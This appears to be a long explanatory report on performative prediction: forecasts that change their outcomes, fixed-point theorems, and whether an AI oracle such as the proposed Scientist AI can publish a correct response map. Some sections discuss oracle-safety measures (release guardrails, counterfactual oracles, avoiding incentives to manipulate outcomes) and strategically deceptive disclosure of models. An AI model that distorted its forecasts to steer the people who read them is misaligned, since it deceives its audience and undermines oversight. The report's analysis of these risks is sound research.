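# When an AI predictor publishes how outcomes depend on its forecasts, and people react to that publication

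## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A self-altering forecast is a forecast whose announcement changes the outcome it describes. The change can help the forecast come true. For example, if the Federal Reserve predicts a recession, firms build fewer factories and a recession becomes more likely (Levmore 2026, *Capital Markets and Oracles*). The change can also make the forecast wrong. In the example philosophers of science usually give, an agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price, the growers believe him and use their land for something else, and the glut never arrives.

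The phenomenon has several names. Philosophers in the 1960s and 1970s wrote about "reflexive predictions". Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, prefers "reactivity" because he focuses on somebody believing the prediction and acting on that belief. Since 2020, computer scientists have studied "performative prediction", in which a machine-learning model shifts the data it was built to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys that work.

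The effect depends on whether anyone who hears the forecast can influence the outcome. Levmore remarks that icebergs do not respond to a captain's warning. But the effect can also occur in natural sciences such as zoology. Some decades ago, many scientists expected the snow leopard to die out soon. Governments and conservation groups acted on the warning, and in 2017, as Harel recounts, the International Union for Conservation of Nature took the species off its endangered list. The forecast failed in the same way as the one about wheat.

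In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private forecasts, which don't affect events because the forecaster keeps them to herself, from public ones. They asked when a public forecast can still come true even though it changes what happens.

### Response maps and self-consistent forecasts

The outcome here is a number between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote or the probability of a traffic jam. When a forecaster announces the forecast p and publishes nothing else, the outcome is f(p), where f is called the response map. If nobody reacts, the outcome is the same for every p, so f is flat. If people follow the forecast, f rises with p. If the audience is contrarian and pushes the outcome away from the announced value, f falls as p rises.

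A forecast p is self-consistent if it is still correct after its announcement, that is, if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses self-consistency as its standard of honesty for a forecaster whose forecasts affect outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that if p and f(p) may differ by any amount, people who hear p can draw no useful conclusion from it. The design of the Scientist AI, a proposed predictor with no goals of its own, includes a related requirement called performative consistency.

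Their example is a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a run on a bank, while its readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. They set

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the newspaper announces 30%, the true probability becomes 24.6%. If it announces 80%, the true probability becomes 82.1%. Both forecasts are slightly wrong. Only 10%, 60% and 90% are correct, because the product is zero at those values. A forecaster who cares only about being correct may pick any of the three, but the bank's depositors would care which one.

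### Morgenstern's regress and the theorem of 1954

A bank with three correct forecasts seems to count against an argument made in 1928 by the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann. Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) sets out his reasoning that any forecast published with authority and reach changes economic activity, and that the change invalidates the forecast. Allowing for the reaction doesn't help the forecaster, because the public also reacts to the corrected forecast, so each correction requires another, without end. Morgenstern compared this to Sherlock Holmes's flight from Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work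 that out too, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover.

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani replied with a paper about prices, and Herbert Simon with one about elections in which voters move towards or away from the candidate leading in the polls. They proved that, for outcomes between 0 and 1, at least one forecast is self-consistent if f is continuous, so that a very small change in the forecast never makes a large change in the outcome.

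The proof can be drawn in a square, with the forecast p along the bottom edge and the outcome f(p) up the side. Forecast and outcome are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph of f starts at the left edge, where p = 0, on or above the diagonal, because no outcome is below 0. It ends at the right edge, where p = 1, on or below the diagonal, because no outcome is above 1. Since f is continuous, its graph must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point f(p) = p. Formally, f(p) − p is at least 0 at p = 0 and at most 0 at p = 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals 0 for some p between 0 and 1 inclusive. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

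The 1954 theorem answers Morgenstern because it concerns the existence of a number, whereas his regress is a procedure in which the forecaster publishes, watches, corrects and publishes again. A forecaster who knows f can look for that number in private and announce it once. The number already accounts for the public's reaction, so correcting it again would give the same figure.

The procedure may never end, even when a correct forecast exists. Suppose that publishing a forecast p produces the outcome f(p) = 1 − p. A forecaster who starts at 0.2 sees an outcome of 0.8, announces 0.8, sees 0.2, and alternates between the two forever. Yet a forecast of 0.5 would produce an outcome of 0.5. The philosopher Roger Buck had taken the theorem to mean that successive corrected forecasts are enough if they converge, because the forecaster eventually catches up with the public's reactions. Grunberg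 and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this reading an "admittedly tempting mistake".

The reply to Morgenstern requires the forecaster to know f. Grunberg and Modigliani thought this added little difficulty, because anyone who can forecast correctly in private must already understand how people form expectations and act on them. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, is less optimistic because the response map depends on how much people believe the forecaster. Each degree of belief therefore has its own correct forecast, and a correct forecast might exist without anybody ever finding it. This is a fair complaint about the theorem as a method, but the theorem still refutes the claim that reactions make correct public forecasts impossible in principle.

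The result holds where f is continuous, and critics have mostly attacked that assumption. Harel collects their examples. In an election with ten voters, a candidate's share can take only eleven values. People hear 42.8752% and 42.9% as the same number, so their response moves in steps. Shoppers refuse to pay $40 when they would have paid $39.99. The election example is a weak objection to a forecaster who gives probabilities, since a candidate's chance of winning may vary smoothly even where the vote count cannot. The other two are harder to answer. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) used the theory of markets under uncertainty to show that, unless the public forecast draws on a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct one may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

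Grunberg and Modigliani granted one exception, an audience that sets out to prove the forecaster wrong. The forecaster is then like a player of matching pennies who has to show her coin first. Grunberg and Modigliani doubted that this mattered in practice, but Harel thinks it might. He suggests that firms under price controls sometimes create shortages on purpose to discredit the official forecast, though he admits that the firms would hide this and that such cases would be hard to verify.

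### The bridge

An audience can defeat every forecast without any such malice. Here is a small case, made up for the purpose. Each morning a forecaster announces the probability p that a certain bridge will jam. If p is below 0.5, drivers think the bridge a good bet, they come, and the probability of a jam becomes 0.8. If p is 0.5 or more, they stay away, and it becomes 0.2. So

f(p) = 0.8 if p < 0.5, and f(p) = 0.2 if p ≥ 0.5.

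This time, no forecast is self-consistent. If the forecast is below 0.5, the correct value is 0.8, and if it is 0.5 or more, the correct value is 0.2. Repeatedly correcting the forecast therefore leads to the endless cycle Morgenstern feared, from 0.2 to 0.8 and back again.

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a similar case involving a car navigation system. An accident has partly blocked the main road after a concert, and the system recommends a small cross-country road as the fastest way out. The drivers only want a clear road, but so many of them take the recommended one that it stops being the fastest.

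No forecast is correct in this example because the graph jumps at 0.5. It stays at 0.8, above the diagonal, until p reaches 0.5, then drops to 0.2, below the diagonal, without passing through the points between. If drivers instead differ in how much risk they will accept, the probability of a jam might fall in a straight line from 0.8 at a forecast of 0.45 to 0.2 at a forecast of 0.55. A forecast of 0.5 would then be correct, because the probability of a jam would also be 0.5. However steep the slope is, there is still a correct forecast as long as the graph has no jump.

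Contrarian behaviour alone also doesn't rule out a correct forecast. The audience with f(p) = 1 − p is as contrarian as the drivers, but a forecast of 0.5 is still correct for it. Palacio-Vera studies a population with many "hermits", people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and uses traffic as an example. In his model, people revise their expectations after each mistake, and a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is.

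A jump in f, the function from the published forecast to the resulting probability, does not by itself rule out a self-consistent forecast. Suppose depositors ignore forecasts of a bank run below 0.5, which leaves its probability at 0.1, but panic at forecasts of 0.5 or more, which raises it to 0.9. The graph of f then jumps upward across the diagonal, where forecast and probability are equal, and both 0.1 and 0.9 are self-consistent. Because the graph must start on or above the diagonal and end on or below it, it can avoid touching the diagonal only by jumping down across it.

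The forecaster's unavoidable error also depends on the size of the jump. Where f drops over the diagonal, she can always find a forecast that is wrong by no more than about half the height of the drop. If people round the forecast to the nearest percent, and f moves in similarly small steps, this error is trivial. At the bridge the drop is 0.6, and the best she can do is announce 0.5 and be wrong by 0.3. Drops that large are likely where many people share a single threshold, for instance where one navigation app diverts everybody once the forecast reaches 50%.

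### Oracles, and the case for publishing the map

An oracle AI would answer questions or make forecasts without pursuing goals of its own in the world. Researchers have proposed it as a safer way to use very capable systems, because it leaves action to people. But its forecasts still affect the world through the people who hear them.

These effects are likely to be large. Levmore observes that the market rarely responds to one investment manager, but that many people and organisations respond to a well-known forecaster who has been right before. An oracle worth consulting would have a record of accuracy. It might also give the same answer to millions of people at once, mostly about things they meant to act on. Its credibility could then make its forecasts less accurate, as Harel notes of scientific theories, which may begin to yield false predictions just when they become public and credible.

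Even when a self-consistent forecast exists, training can reward a different one. The usual way to reward honest forecasts is a strictly proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her real beliefs. This guarantee holds only if her report does not influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every such rule there are response maps whose only self-consistent forecast does not get the best expected score. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

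In the bridge example, the bridge will jam with probability 80% if the announced probability is below 50%, and with probability 20% if the announced probability is 50% or more. Even an honest oracle that knows this function, f, exactly has no accurate single number to announce, so the problem does not come from incentives. The oracle could announce 50% and be wrong by 30 percentage points. It could seal its forecast in an envelope so that nobody reacts to it, which is roughly how Levmore would like to see forecasters tested, but drivers need the forecast before they set out. It could name a set of values instead of one. Or it could publish f itself, which is everything it knows about the matter.

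That is the response map itself, and publishing it seems to let the oracle answer honestly. Neither statement commits the oracle to a forecast that the drivers can make false by reacting to it, and both appear to be true. They are also useful, because a city engineer can learn from them that traffic on this bridge changes sharply at a single threshold, which she could not learn from any single forecast.

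People make similar predictions every day. Levmore imagines a teacher who tells a student that he will pass if he studies three hours a day. A warning that he will fail could instead frighten him into studying and passing, which would make the warning false. When a prediction covers both what happens if the listener acts and what happens if he does not, Levmore writes, "there is no room for self-negation". He adds that such predictions are hard to disprove. The map is too, because the oracle can make at most one announcement on any given morning, which tests at most one of the two statements.

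The comparison is imperfect because the teacher's condition is about what the student does, while the conditions in the map are about what the oracle announces. The function f gives the outcome for drivers who hear an announcement and have read nothing else. Once the oracle publishes the map, drivers can read that too, and its statements may no longer be true.

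## What a published map claims

Suppose the city publishes the oracle's response map for the bridge as a two-row table that gives 80% for announcements below 50% and 20% for all others. The city could mean three different things by this table, and the table may be true in one sense but false in another.

Write m for the published map and m(p) for its entry for the forecast p. The three possible claims are:

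- **Claim A.** The outcome m(p) would follow if the oracle announced p and nobody published anything else. In symbols, m(p) = f(p).
- **Claim B.** The outcome m(p) will follow if the oracle announces p now that the map is public. This outcome may depend on the whole map as well as on the forecast, so it needs its own symbol, F(m, p), the reaction to the map. Claim B holds if m(p) = F(m, p) for every p, and a map with that property is self-consistent.
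- **Claim C.** Claim B holds, and so does one extra entry. The city may publish the map on a morning when the oracle announces nothing, and the own-publication entry gives the probability of a jam on such a morning.

### The claims at the bridge

Claim A is true at the bridge, because the table is a copy of f and the oracle knows f exactly. Nothing the drivers do after reading the table can make claim A false, because the claim covers only mornings when they have heard no more than a forecast. But once the city publishes the table, claim A doesn't cover any later morning.

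Claim B depends on how drivers use the table. A face-value reader believes the announced forecast and ignores the map. If all drivers are like this, F(m, p) = f(p), and the table is as correct after publication as before. A map reader, on hearing p, looks up m(p) and believes that instead. If she reacts to a number she has looked up as she would to the same number in an announcement, then F(m, p) = f(m(p)), and the table fails:

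| Announced forecast | Entry in the table | Outcome with face-value readers | Outcome with map readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 70% | 20% | 20% | 80% |

When drivers read the map, both entries are wrong by 60 percentage points. If the oracle announces 30%, they find 80% in the table, expect a jam and stay away, so the road is probably clear.

The column for face-value readers shows that a map can be correct even if every forecast it covers is wrong. For example, when the oracle announces 30%, the bridge jams with probability 80%. The table lists that 80%, so its entry is correct even though the 30% forecast is wrong.

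For claim C, suppose that the bridge jams with probability 60% on mornings without a forecast, because drivers follow their habits. The city adds a line to the table: if we publish this and the oracle announces nothing, the probability of a jam is 60%. On a silent morning, that line gives drivers who read it a forecast for that morning. If they treat it like any other forecast of 60%, they stay away and the probability falls to 20%. The line can therefore fail in the same way as any other forecast. Maps that cover their own publication have the same problem. Leaving the line out avoids the false statement, but the map then omits silent mornings, which are one of the situations its own publication creates.

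### How the Scientist AI would compute an entry

The city needs a way to work out the entries, and the Scientist AI is one detailed proposal for doing so. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into a Predictor, which makes the predictions, and a Scaffold, which decides what to release.

Engineers train the Predictor on a fixed collection of records, each marked either as a fact, such as a measurement, or as something a named source claimed. The goal is to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad set of initial assumptions and those records. Given a context x and a possible event y, the Predictor returns Q(y | x), its probability for y. In the bridge example, x describes the morning and y is a jam.

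The number the system releases is a separate variable, the deployed output, and the Predictor can answer questions about what would happen if that output had a certain value. Bengio and colleagues write this condition as do(output = q), which means setting the output to q rather than observing that it is q. If a commuter hears that a good forecaster has announced 80%, she learns something about the traffic, because the forecaster probably had a reason, such as a football match. If somebody sets the announcement to 80% by hand, the number is no evidence of a match and only changes what drivers do. The design therefore requires that an intervention on the output change the Predictor's probabilities for the future but not for the past.

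Interventions also give meaning to entries for forecasts that the oracle would never choose. If the oracle is certain not to announce 30%, an ordinary probability "given that it announces 30%" is undefined. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier description of the Scientist AI, warns of the same difficulty when a hypothetical contradicts the training data, because any probability could then appear valid. With a causal model of how announcements affect drivers, the Predictor can still get an answer by setting the announcement to 30% and working out the effects.

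The Predictor can thus compute the response map one query at a time. With the output set to 0.3, it gives a jam probability of 0.8, and with the output set to 0.7, it gives 0.2. In this design, released numbers have a fixed number of binary digits, so the complete map is a finite table, which would have 127 entries with seven digits.

The Predictor receives no training signal from the effects of releasing its forecasts. Engineers must not reward it for those effects or use them to choose between candidate Predictors. If the bridge jams after an announcement, the jam can still be included as an ordinary observation in a larger dataset for a later training run. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, where Bengio and several of his co-authors work, explains the purpose of this rule. The Predictor has to be able to forecast the consequences of releasing a forecast, but if training never rewards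 it for preferring some consequences to others, it has no incentive to distort its probabilities to bring them about.

The Scaffold is program code that queries the Predictor and then releases or withholds an answer. It also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing a number, it compares how probable a specified harm is if it releases the number and if it gives no answer. It withholds the number if releasing it would raise that probability by at least a set threshold.

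When the Scaffold wants to release a forecast q, Bengio and colleagues ask it to meet the performative prediction consistency constraint,

q = Q(y | x, do(output = q)).

If the Predictor is accurate, the right-hand side is f(q), so the constraint requires a self-consistent forecast. Bengio and colleagues remark that "several such fixed points may exist, or none at all". If there are several, the Scaffold chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted probability of harm. If there are none, it can release a number that approximately minimises the gap between the two sides.

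At the bridge, the Scaffold would therefore announce 50%, the least wrong forecast, even though the Predictor's own forecast given that announcement is 20%. The design permits this because the Predictor's forecast is honest and the Scaffold chose the announcement by a public rule, but the drivers hear only the 50%.

### The constraint for a released map

Bengio and colleagues state their constraint for a single number. But when the Scaffold releases a map, drivers can react to that too, so the map also needs a constraint, which can be derived in the same way.

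Suppose the Scaffold first collects its entries by setting only the forecast:

m(p) = Q(jam | morning, do(output = p)).

These answers make up f, so the table is correct as claim A. The Scaffold then publishes it. From that moment the drivers' world contains a published map that none of the queries mentioned. To predict what will happen in that world, the Predictor has to take the map as given as well. The constraint for a released map is therefore

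m(p) = Q(jam | morning, do(map = m), do(output = p)) for every p.

The right-hand side is the Predictor's estimate of F(m, p), so this equation is the condition for a self-consistent map. If the Predictor is accurate, a map that meets the condition is correct as claim B. Claim C requires one more equation, in which the map is public and the output is "no prediction", a value the design already includes.

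A single forecast has to satisfy one equation with one unknown. With seven binary digits, a map has to satisfy 127 equations, and each may involve all 127 entries, because a driver who hears 30% can read the whole table. Whether these equations have a solution depends on how people read the map. They are easier to satisfy in one respect, because the entry for p has to equal the outcome but p itself doesn't. So if drivers take the forecast at face value, the bridge has a correct map even though it has no correct forecast.

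So a Scaffold can build a false table from true answers. Each of the Predictor's answers was right for a morning with one announcement and no map. The table becomes false when the Scaffold releases the answers together and lets people read them as claim B. Checking the entries one at a time wouldn't catch this. The guardrail, as Bengio and colleagues define it, evaluates the release of one answer while leaving the rule for all other queries unchanged. They acknowledge that many individually acceptable releases could add up to a larger effect, which designers must check for separately.

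The design does allow the right question, one about the effects of publishing an answer to another question. Its formal language is built in levels, and each level adds statements about what the system released in answer to questions from the level below. Bengio and colleagues admit that the language still does not include interventions themselves, and they leave a fully rigorous treatment to later work.

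### Counterfactual answers and the wrong world

Once the map is public, Claim A is counterfactual, and researchers have disagreed about whether an oracle should make counterfactual claims. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) contains the best-known proposal, in which a random event occasionally erases the oracle's answer before anyone sees it, and the oracle learns only from those cases. It therefore learns to predict what happens when nobody reads its answer, and it gains nothing from a self-fulfilling prophecy.

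In the experiment, an oracle predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If investors and consumers see a prediction, the company's profit becomes the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have made 6, a perfectly trained oracle predicts 6, and once people read this, the profit becomes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The prediction is correct for the case where it is erased before anyone sees it, but 1.8 too low when people read it. A self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

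Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking what would happen if the asker never learned the answer. She intends to read it, so she knows when she asks that the assumption will be false. If the outcome depends on what she comes to believe, Heitzig writes, the counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world". He would have the oracle predict what happens after people read its report, and give a set of values where reporting a single number would force it to choose among them.

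The objection also applies to claim A, which assumes that drivers have heard a forecast and nothing else. That is false of anyone reading the table. A driver who has read the table and hears a forecast of 30% wants to know how likely a jam is this morning, but the table's 80% is the probability when drivers haven't seen the table.

A defender of claim A can point out that a statement with a false condition may still be true, and that some people want exactly that information. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking an oracle about future risks. People who ask for warnings hope to prevent what the oracle predicts, so they want to know what would happen if they did nothing. Similarly, the engineer who wants to understand the bridge is asking how drivers respond to forecasts, which is a question about f even if the city has since published a map.

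Counterfactual estimates are also hard to do without. The guardrail compares what happens if the Scaffold releases an answer with what happens if it doesn't, and at most one of these will occur. Heitzig's own method starts by estimating the outcome for every report the oracle might make, including an empty one, although it will make only one. These are claim A estimates, used internally to decide what to publish. His objection is therefore best read as one about what the oracle should report to its audience, and he is right about that in the drivers' case. A city that publishes the table as claim A should print the condition next to it, and even then the table is poor guidance for anyone about to drive to the bridge.

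"Nothing else" also has to cover what other forecasters publish, which makes the condition stricter than it looks. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, note that a model that assumes nobody sees its own output may still expect other models to predict that output, and people to read those predictions. Rubi and Johannes, writing on the Alignment Forum, imagine two companies that each ask an oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that its own answer stays hidden but that people read the other's. Each therefore responds to the other's forecast, and they settle only on a self-consistent one, which hiding the answers was meant to avoid. At the bridge, if a navigation company publishes a rival map, claim A has to set that map aside too, which moves the claim further from the drivers' actual situation.

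Rubi and Johannes also discuss having the oracle predict what would happen if a simpler oracle that gives fixed probabilities replaced it. If the simpler oracle always announced a 30% chance of a jam at the bridge, the real oracle would predict a jam with probability 80%. That is the response map's entry for 30%, so under their proposal the oracle reports a single entry of claim A. If the city then broadcast that 80% as the morning's forecast, drivers would stay away and the probability of a jam would be 20%.

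### Which entries anyone can check

The city makes one announcement each morning, so it can test only one entry at a time. A single morning is a weak test, because one clear road doesn't refute an 80% chance of congestion. Checking an entry takes many mornings with the same announcement.

Announcing different forecasts on different mornings isn't enough to test f. Suppose the oracle announces 30% whenever it is dry and 70% whenever it rains, and over a year the bridge jams on 80% of dry mornings and 20% of wet ones. Drivers may be responding to the forecasts, as f implies, or they may be ignoring them and staying at home when it rains. Announcing 70% on a dry morning would lower the probability of a jam to 20% under the first explanation but leave it at 80% under the second. We can't tell from the records which explanation is right, because they contain no dry morning with a forecast of 70%.

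*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner et al., 2022) proves a general version of this result. If a forecast is a fixed function of the facts that also influence the outcome, then data gathered under that forecast cannot in general identify the forecast's own effect without some further structure. Statisticians call this problem a lack of overlap, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it for risk scores that inform decisions about people. To compare similar cases that received different predictions, researchers need some randomness in who receives which prediction.

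Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, supply the randomness directly. They assign one of two predictions to each case by the equivalent of a coin toss and test whether the outcomes differ between the two groups. In the simplest setting, where the outcome depends only on the prediction, let a and b be its probabilities after the two predictions. At the usual 5% significance level, they estimate that each group needs at least

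N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

cases. For the bridge, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, which gives N ≈ 5.3, so six mornings with each forecast might be enough. If the probabilities were 50% and 45%, N would be about 766, and the experiment would take more than four years of mornings. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for cases like this, where the available trials are too few to detect the effect.

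Even a successful test shows only that two entries differ. Finding out whether the first is 80% or 75% takes more mornings, and each of the other entries in a table of 127 needs its own mornings of testing, unless the city assumes that nearby forecasts have similar effects. Random announcements are also a problem for an oracle meant to be honest, because they don't express what it expects. Gower-Winter and Krempl note that random predictions may be unethical in medicine.

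Before the city publishes the map, a random forecast gives evidence about f(p), and so about claim A; afterwards, it gives evidence about F(m, p), and so about claim B. Once the map is published, the city can test claim A only on drivers who don't know about it. It can test the own-publication entry only on mornings when the oracle announces nothing. If the city replaces the map with a corrected one, m′, it has to start collecting evidence again, because drivers may react to m′ differently than they did to m.

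Most entries will therefore rest on indirect evidence. For the Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues require that the causal mechanisms behind future events also operated in past events, so what drivers did after old forecasts is evidence of what they would do after a new one. They also suggest setting up small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. This evidence supports claim A reasonably well, since people have long reacted to forecasts. There is less evidence for claim B, because hardly anyone has ever had a whole response map to react to.

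One of Heitzig's open questions is how to estimate outcomes for reports that the oracle never makes. Rubi and Johannes see a danger in training on such outcomes. Because nobody can verify a counterfactual, training may favour an oracle that models a more predictable but less accurate world. At the bridge, the Scaffold's own rule makes the gap in the evidence worse. The Scaffold announces 50% every morning because the constraint comes closest to holding at that forecast, so a mistaken entry for 30% could stay in the table for years.

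## Why people would react to the map itself

Whether the city's table stays accurate once it is public depends on how many drivers read it and how they react. They may stop believing the announced forecast, they may learn something about other drivers, and a few may want to prove the table wrong.

### A forecast next to its own correction

Suppose the oracle announces a 30% chance of a jam on a morning when the table is public. A driver looks up 30% in the table and finds an entry of 80%. Both numbers come from the same source and concern the same jam, so at least one is wrong. She has good reason to drop the 30%, because only the entry accounts for the effect of announcing 30%. If she trusts the oracle at all, she believes the entry, m(p), over the announced forecast, p.

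The conflict arises only where the map's entry differs from the forecast. In the newspaper's bank example, f(60%) is 60%, so a depositor who hears 60% and checks the map finds the same number and has no reason to adjust. A depositor who hears 30% finds 24.6%, a difference few people would act on. In the bridge example, every forecast differs from its entry by at least 30 percentage points, so a driver who checks always has a reason to distrust the announcement.

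Someone who reads the map uses the announced forecast only to find a row in the table. She reacts the same way to 10%, 30% and 49%, because the table gives 80% for all three.

She might instead distrust both numbers, since a source that announces 30% and prints 80% next to it looks careless or dishonest. But drivers can compare the table with what happens on the road. As long as few of them read it, its entries will be more accurate than the announcements, and drivers will come to trust it more. More of them will then read it, and their reactions will make it less accurate.

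### What the map teaches people about one another

A forecast concerns one morning's traffic, but the table also shows that drivers change their minds together at 50%. Someone who learns this can use it on other days and other roads, such as a second bridge that the city has never mapped. Or she may decide that forecasts send everybody the same way at once, and go back to leaving home at seven regardless of the forecast.

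Harel distinguishes scientific theories, which are general, from the particular predictions scientists deduce from them. A map is closer to a theory, and each entry is a prediction deduced from it. People can therefore react to the map before the oracle has announced anything.

Publication also lets each driver know that the others have seen the table. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, makes this argument about prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a public probability. Many people may privately suspect that a candidate is finished, but they have little reason to act until they know that others suspect it too, which they can learn from a public price. His main example is the American presidential debate of June 2024. On the betting site Polymarket, the odds that Joe Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% before the debate to roughly 50% the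 next day. In Nechepurenko's account, donors, party figures and journalists then responded to the price as well as to the debate.

He doesn't measure that response, and he cites earlier research that found that public forecasts have mixed and often overstated effects on behaviour. The argument is more convincing for a response map than for a price, because the map shows people how others will react, which they would have to guess with a price.

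### Acting against the entry

Some people may dislike being predicted, and they may dislike a map more than a forecast because it describes how they respond to forecasts. A driver who resents this could look up the map's entry for a traffic forecast and act to make the predicted outcome less likely.

There is little evidence for this reaction. Macmillan Learning, a textbook publisher, hosts a post about a bus whose display asked people to call 911. Hundreds of drivers were on the road, and several called. One thought the display was a false alarm but called anyway because he did not want to be "a victim of the bystander effect". He knew that people are less likely to help when others are present, and he acted against that pattern. But calling took almost no effort, and he may have been following his conscience rather than trying to defy a prediction. Grunberg and Modigliani doubted that audiences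 often set out to defeat forecasters, and one anecdote is not enough to reject their view, so defiance is an assumption here.

Defiance would also be hard to detect at the bridge. A driver who sees an entry of 80% and wants to falsify it stays at home to help keep the road clear, but so does a driver who believes the entry and wants a clear road. At a bank, the two motives lead to different actions. If the entry is a 90% chance of a run, a depositor who believes it withdraws her money, while one who wants to falsify it leaves his in.

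### A model with a share of map readers

The simplest way to model map readers mathematically is to suppose that they make up a share s of the audience and that face-value readers make up the remaining 1 − s. The model below was worked out for this report, using the bridge example.

As before, drivers react to a number they look up the same way they would if it were announced, so f gives the outcome for any belief they all share.

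With a mixed audience, the announcement p leaves face-value readers believing p and map readers believing m(p). Let c(b) be the share of drivers who come to the bridge when they believe b. The total share who come is then

C = (1 − s) c(p) + s c(m(p)).

Suppose the probability of a jam rises in a straight line with the share who come. The probability for the mixed audience is then the weighted average of the probabilities for the two groups taken alone:

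F(m, p) = (1 − s) f(p) + s f(m(p)).

Suppose 90% of drivers come if they believe a figure below 50%, and 30% come otherwise. Suppose also that the probability of a jam is the share who come minus 10 percentage points. This reproduces the familiar 80% and 20%. If the oracle announces 30% and half the drivers look it up, 90% of one half and 30% of the other half come, which is 60% of all drivers. The probability of a jam is then 50%. The formula gives the same result, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

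If the city publishes f itself, the model gives these outcomes:

| Share of map readers | Jam probability after "30%" (entry 80%) | Jam probability after "70%" (entry 20%) | Error of each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 0 points |
| 10% | 74% | 26% | 6 points |
| 25% | 65% | 35% | 15 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 30 points |
| 100% | 20% | 80% | 60 points |

Each entry is wrong by 60 points times s, the share of drivers who read the map. If few drivers read it, the error does little harm but is hard for the city to detect. If a tenth read it, the city would have to tell 80% from 74%. By Gower-Winter and Krempl's sample-size formula, that takes about 378 mornings with the same announcement before the map is published and as many afterwards. If half the drivers read it, 20 such mornings before and 20 after would be enough.

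When exactly half of the drivers read the table, the probability of a jam is 50% whatever the oracle announces. Publishing the table therefore makes a 50% forecast correct, which it could not have been before, but also makes every row of the table wrong.

The table also shows a limit to the argument from credibility. After an announcement of 30%, the map's entry of 80% is closer to the truth than the announcement only if fewer than about 42% of drivers read the map. If more do, a driver would do better to believe the 30%, even though the oracle never had any grounds for it. Looking up the entry therefore makes sense for a driver who thinks few others do. If she expects the others to look it up too, what she should believe depends on how many steps ahead people reason.

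### Where the model comes from and what it leaves out

The ingredients of the model appear in earlier work. In *Performative Power in Science*, the philosopher van Basshuysen argues that the effect of a published claim depends on how many people it reaches, how many of them accept it, and how much it matters to them. He reports that Morgenstern had earlier compared forecasts that reach the whole economy and carry full authority with forecasts that reach only parts of it and are partly believed. The share s can be broken down in the same way. If half of all drivers have seen the table, 40% of those look up the morning's forecast, and half of those believe it, s is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%.

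Nechepurenko writes the total response to a market price as a weighted sum over several audiences, such as voters, donors and journalists, each with its own sensitivity. The bridge model is a special case with two audiences that differ only in which number they believe.

There is also a precedent for letting outcomes depend on what an institution discloses rather than on what it knows or uses. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, study a bank that shows applicants a simple credit-scoring model and decides on loans with another. Applicants adapt to the model they can see. The bank's average loss is then

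E[ℓ(z; θ_M)], with the data z drawn from D(θ_D),

where θ_D is the disclosed model, θ_M is the model in use, D(θ_D) is the distribution of applicants after they have adapted, and ℓ is the loss on each one. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that the bank can do better by disclosing a model it doesn't use. The same temptation exists at the bridge, because map readers react to m(p) whether or not it is accurate. A city that wanted an empty road could print 80% in every row. If all drivers read the map and believed it, they would always stay away, and the probability of a jam would always be 20%.

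The formula for F rests on several assumptions. The averaging is the most fragile, because it requires the probability of a jam to change linearly with the share of drivers who come. Suppose instead that the probability is 80% when more than 70% of drivers come, and 20% otherwise. If half the drivers read the map and the announcement is 30%, then 60% of drivers come, as before. The probability of a jam is now 20%, but the formula would still give 50%. The averaging doesn't require linearity if s is instead the proportion of mornings on which the whole audience reads the map, for instance because the radio sometimes broadcasts the entry with the forecast.

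The model also assumes that each person fully believes one of the two numbers, but partial belief can lead to a different outcome. Suppose every driver hears 30%, reads 80% and settles on the midpoint, 55%. They all stay away, and the probability of a jam is 20%. If instead half of them believe 30% and half believe 80%, the probability is 50%. So of the cases van Basshuysen takes from Morgenstern, s describes partial reach well but partial belief badly.

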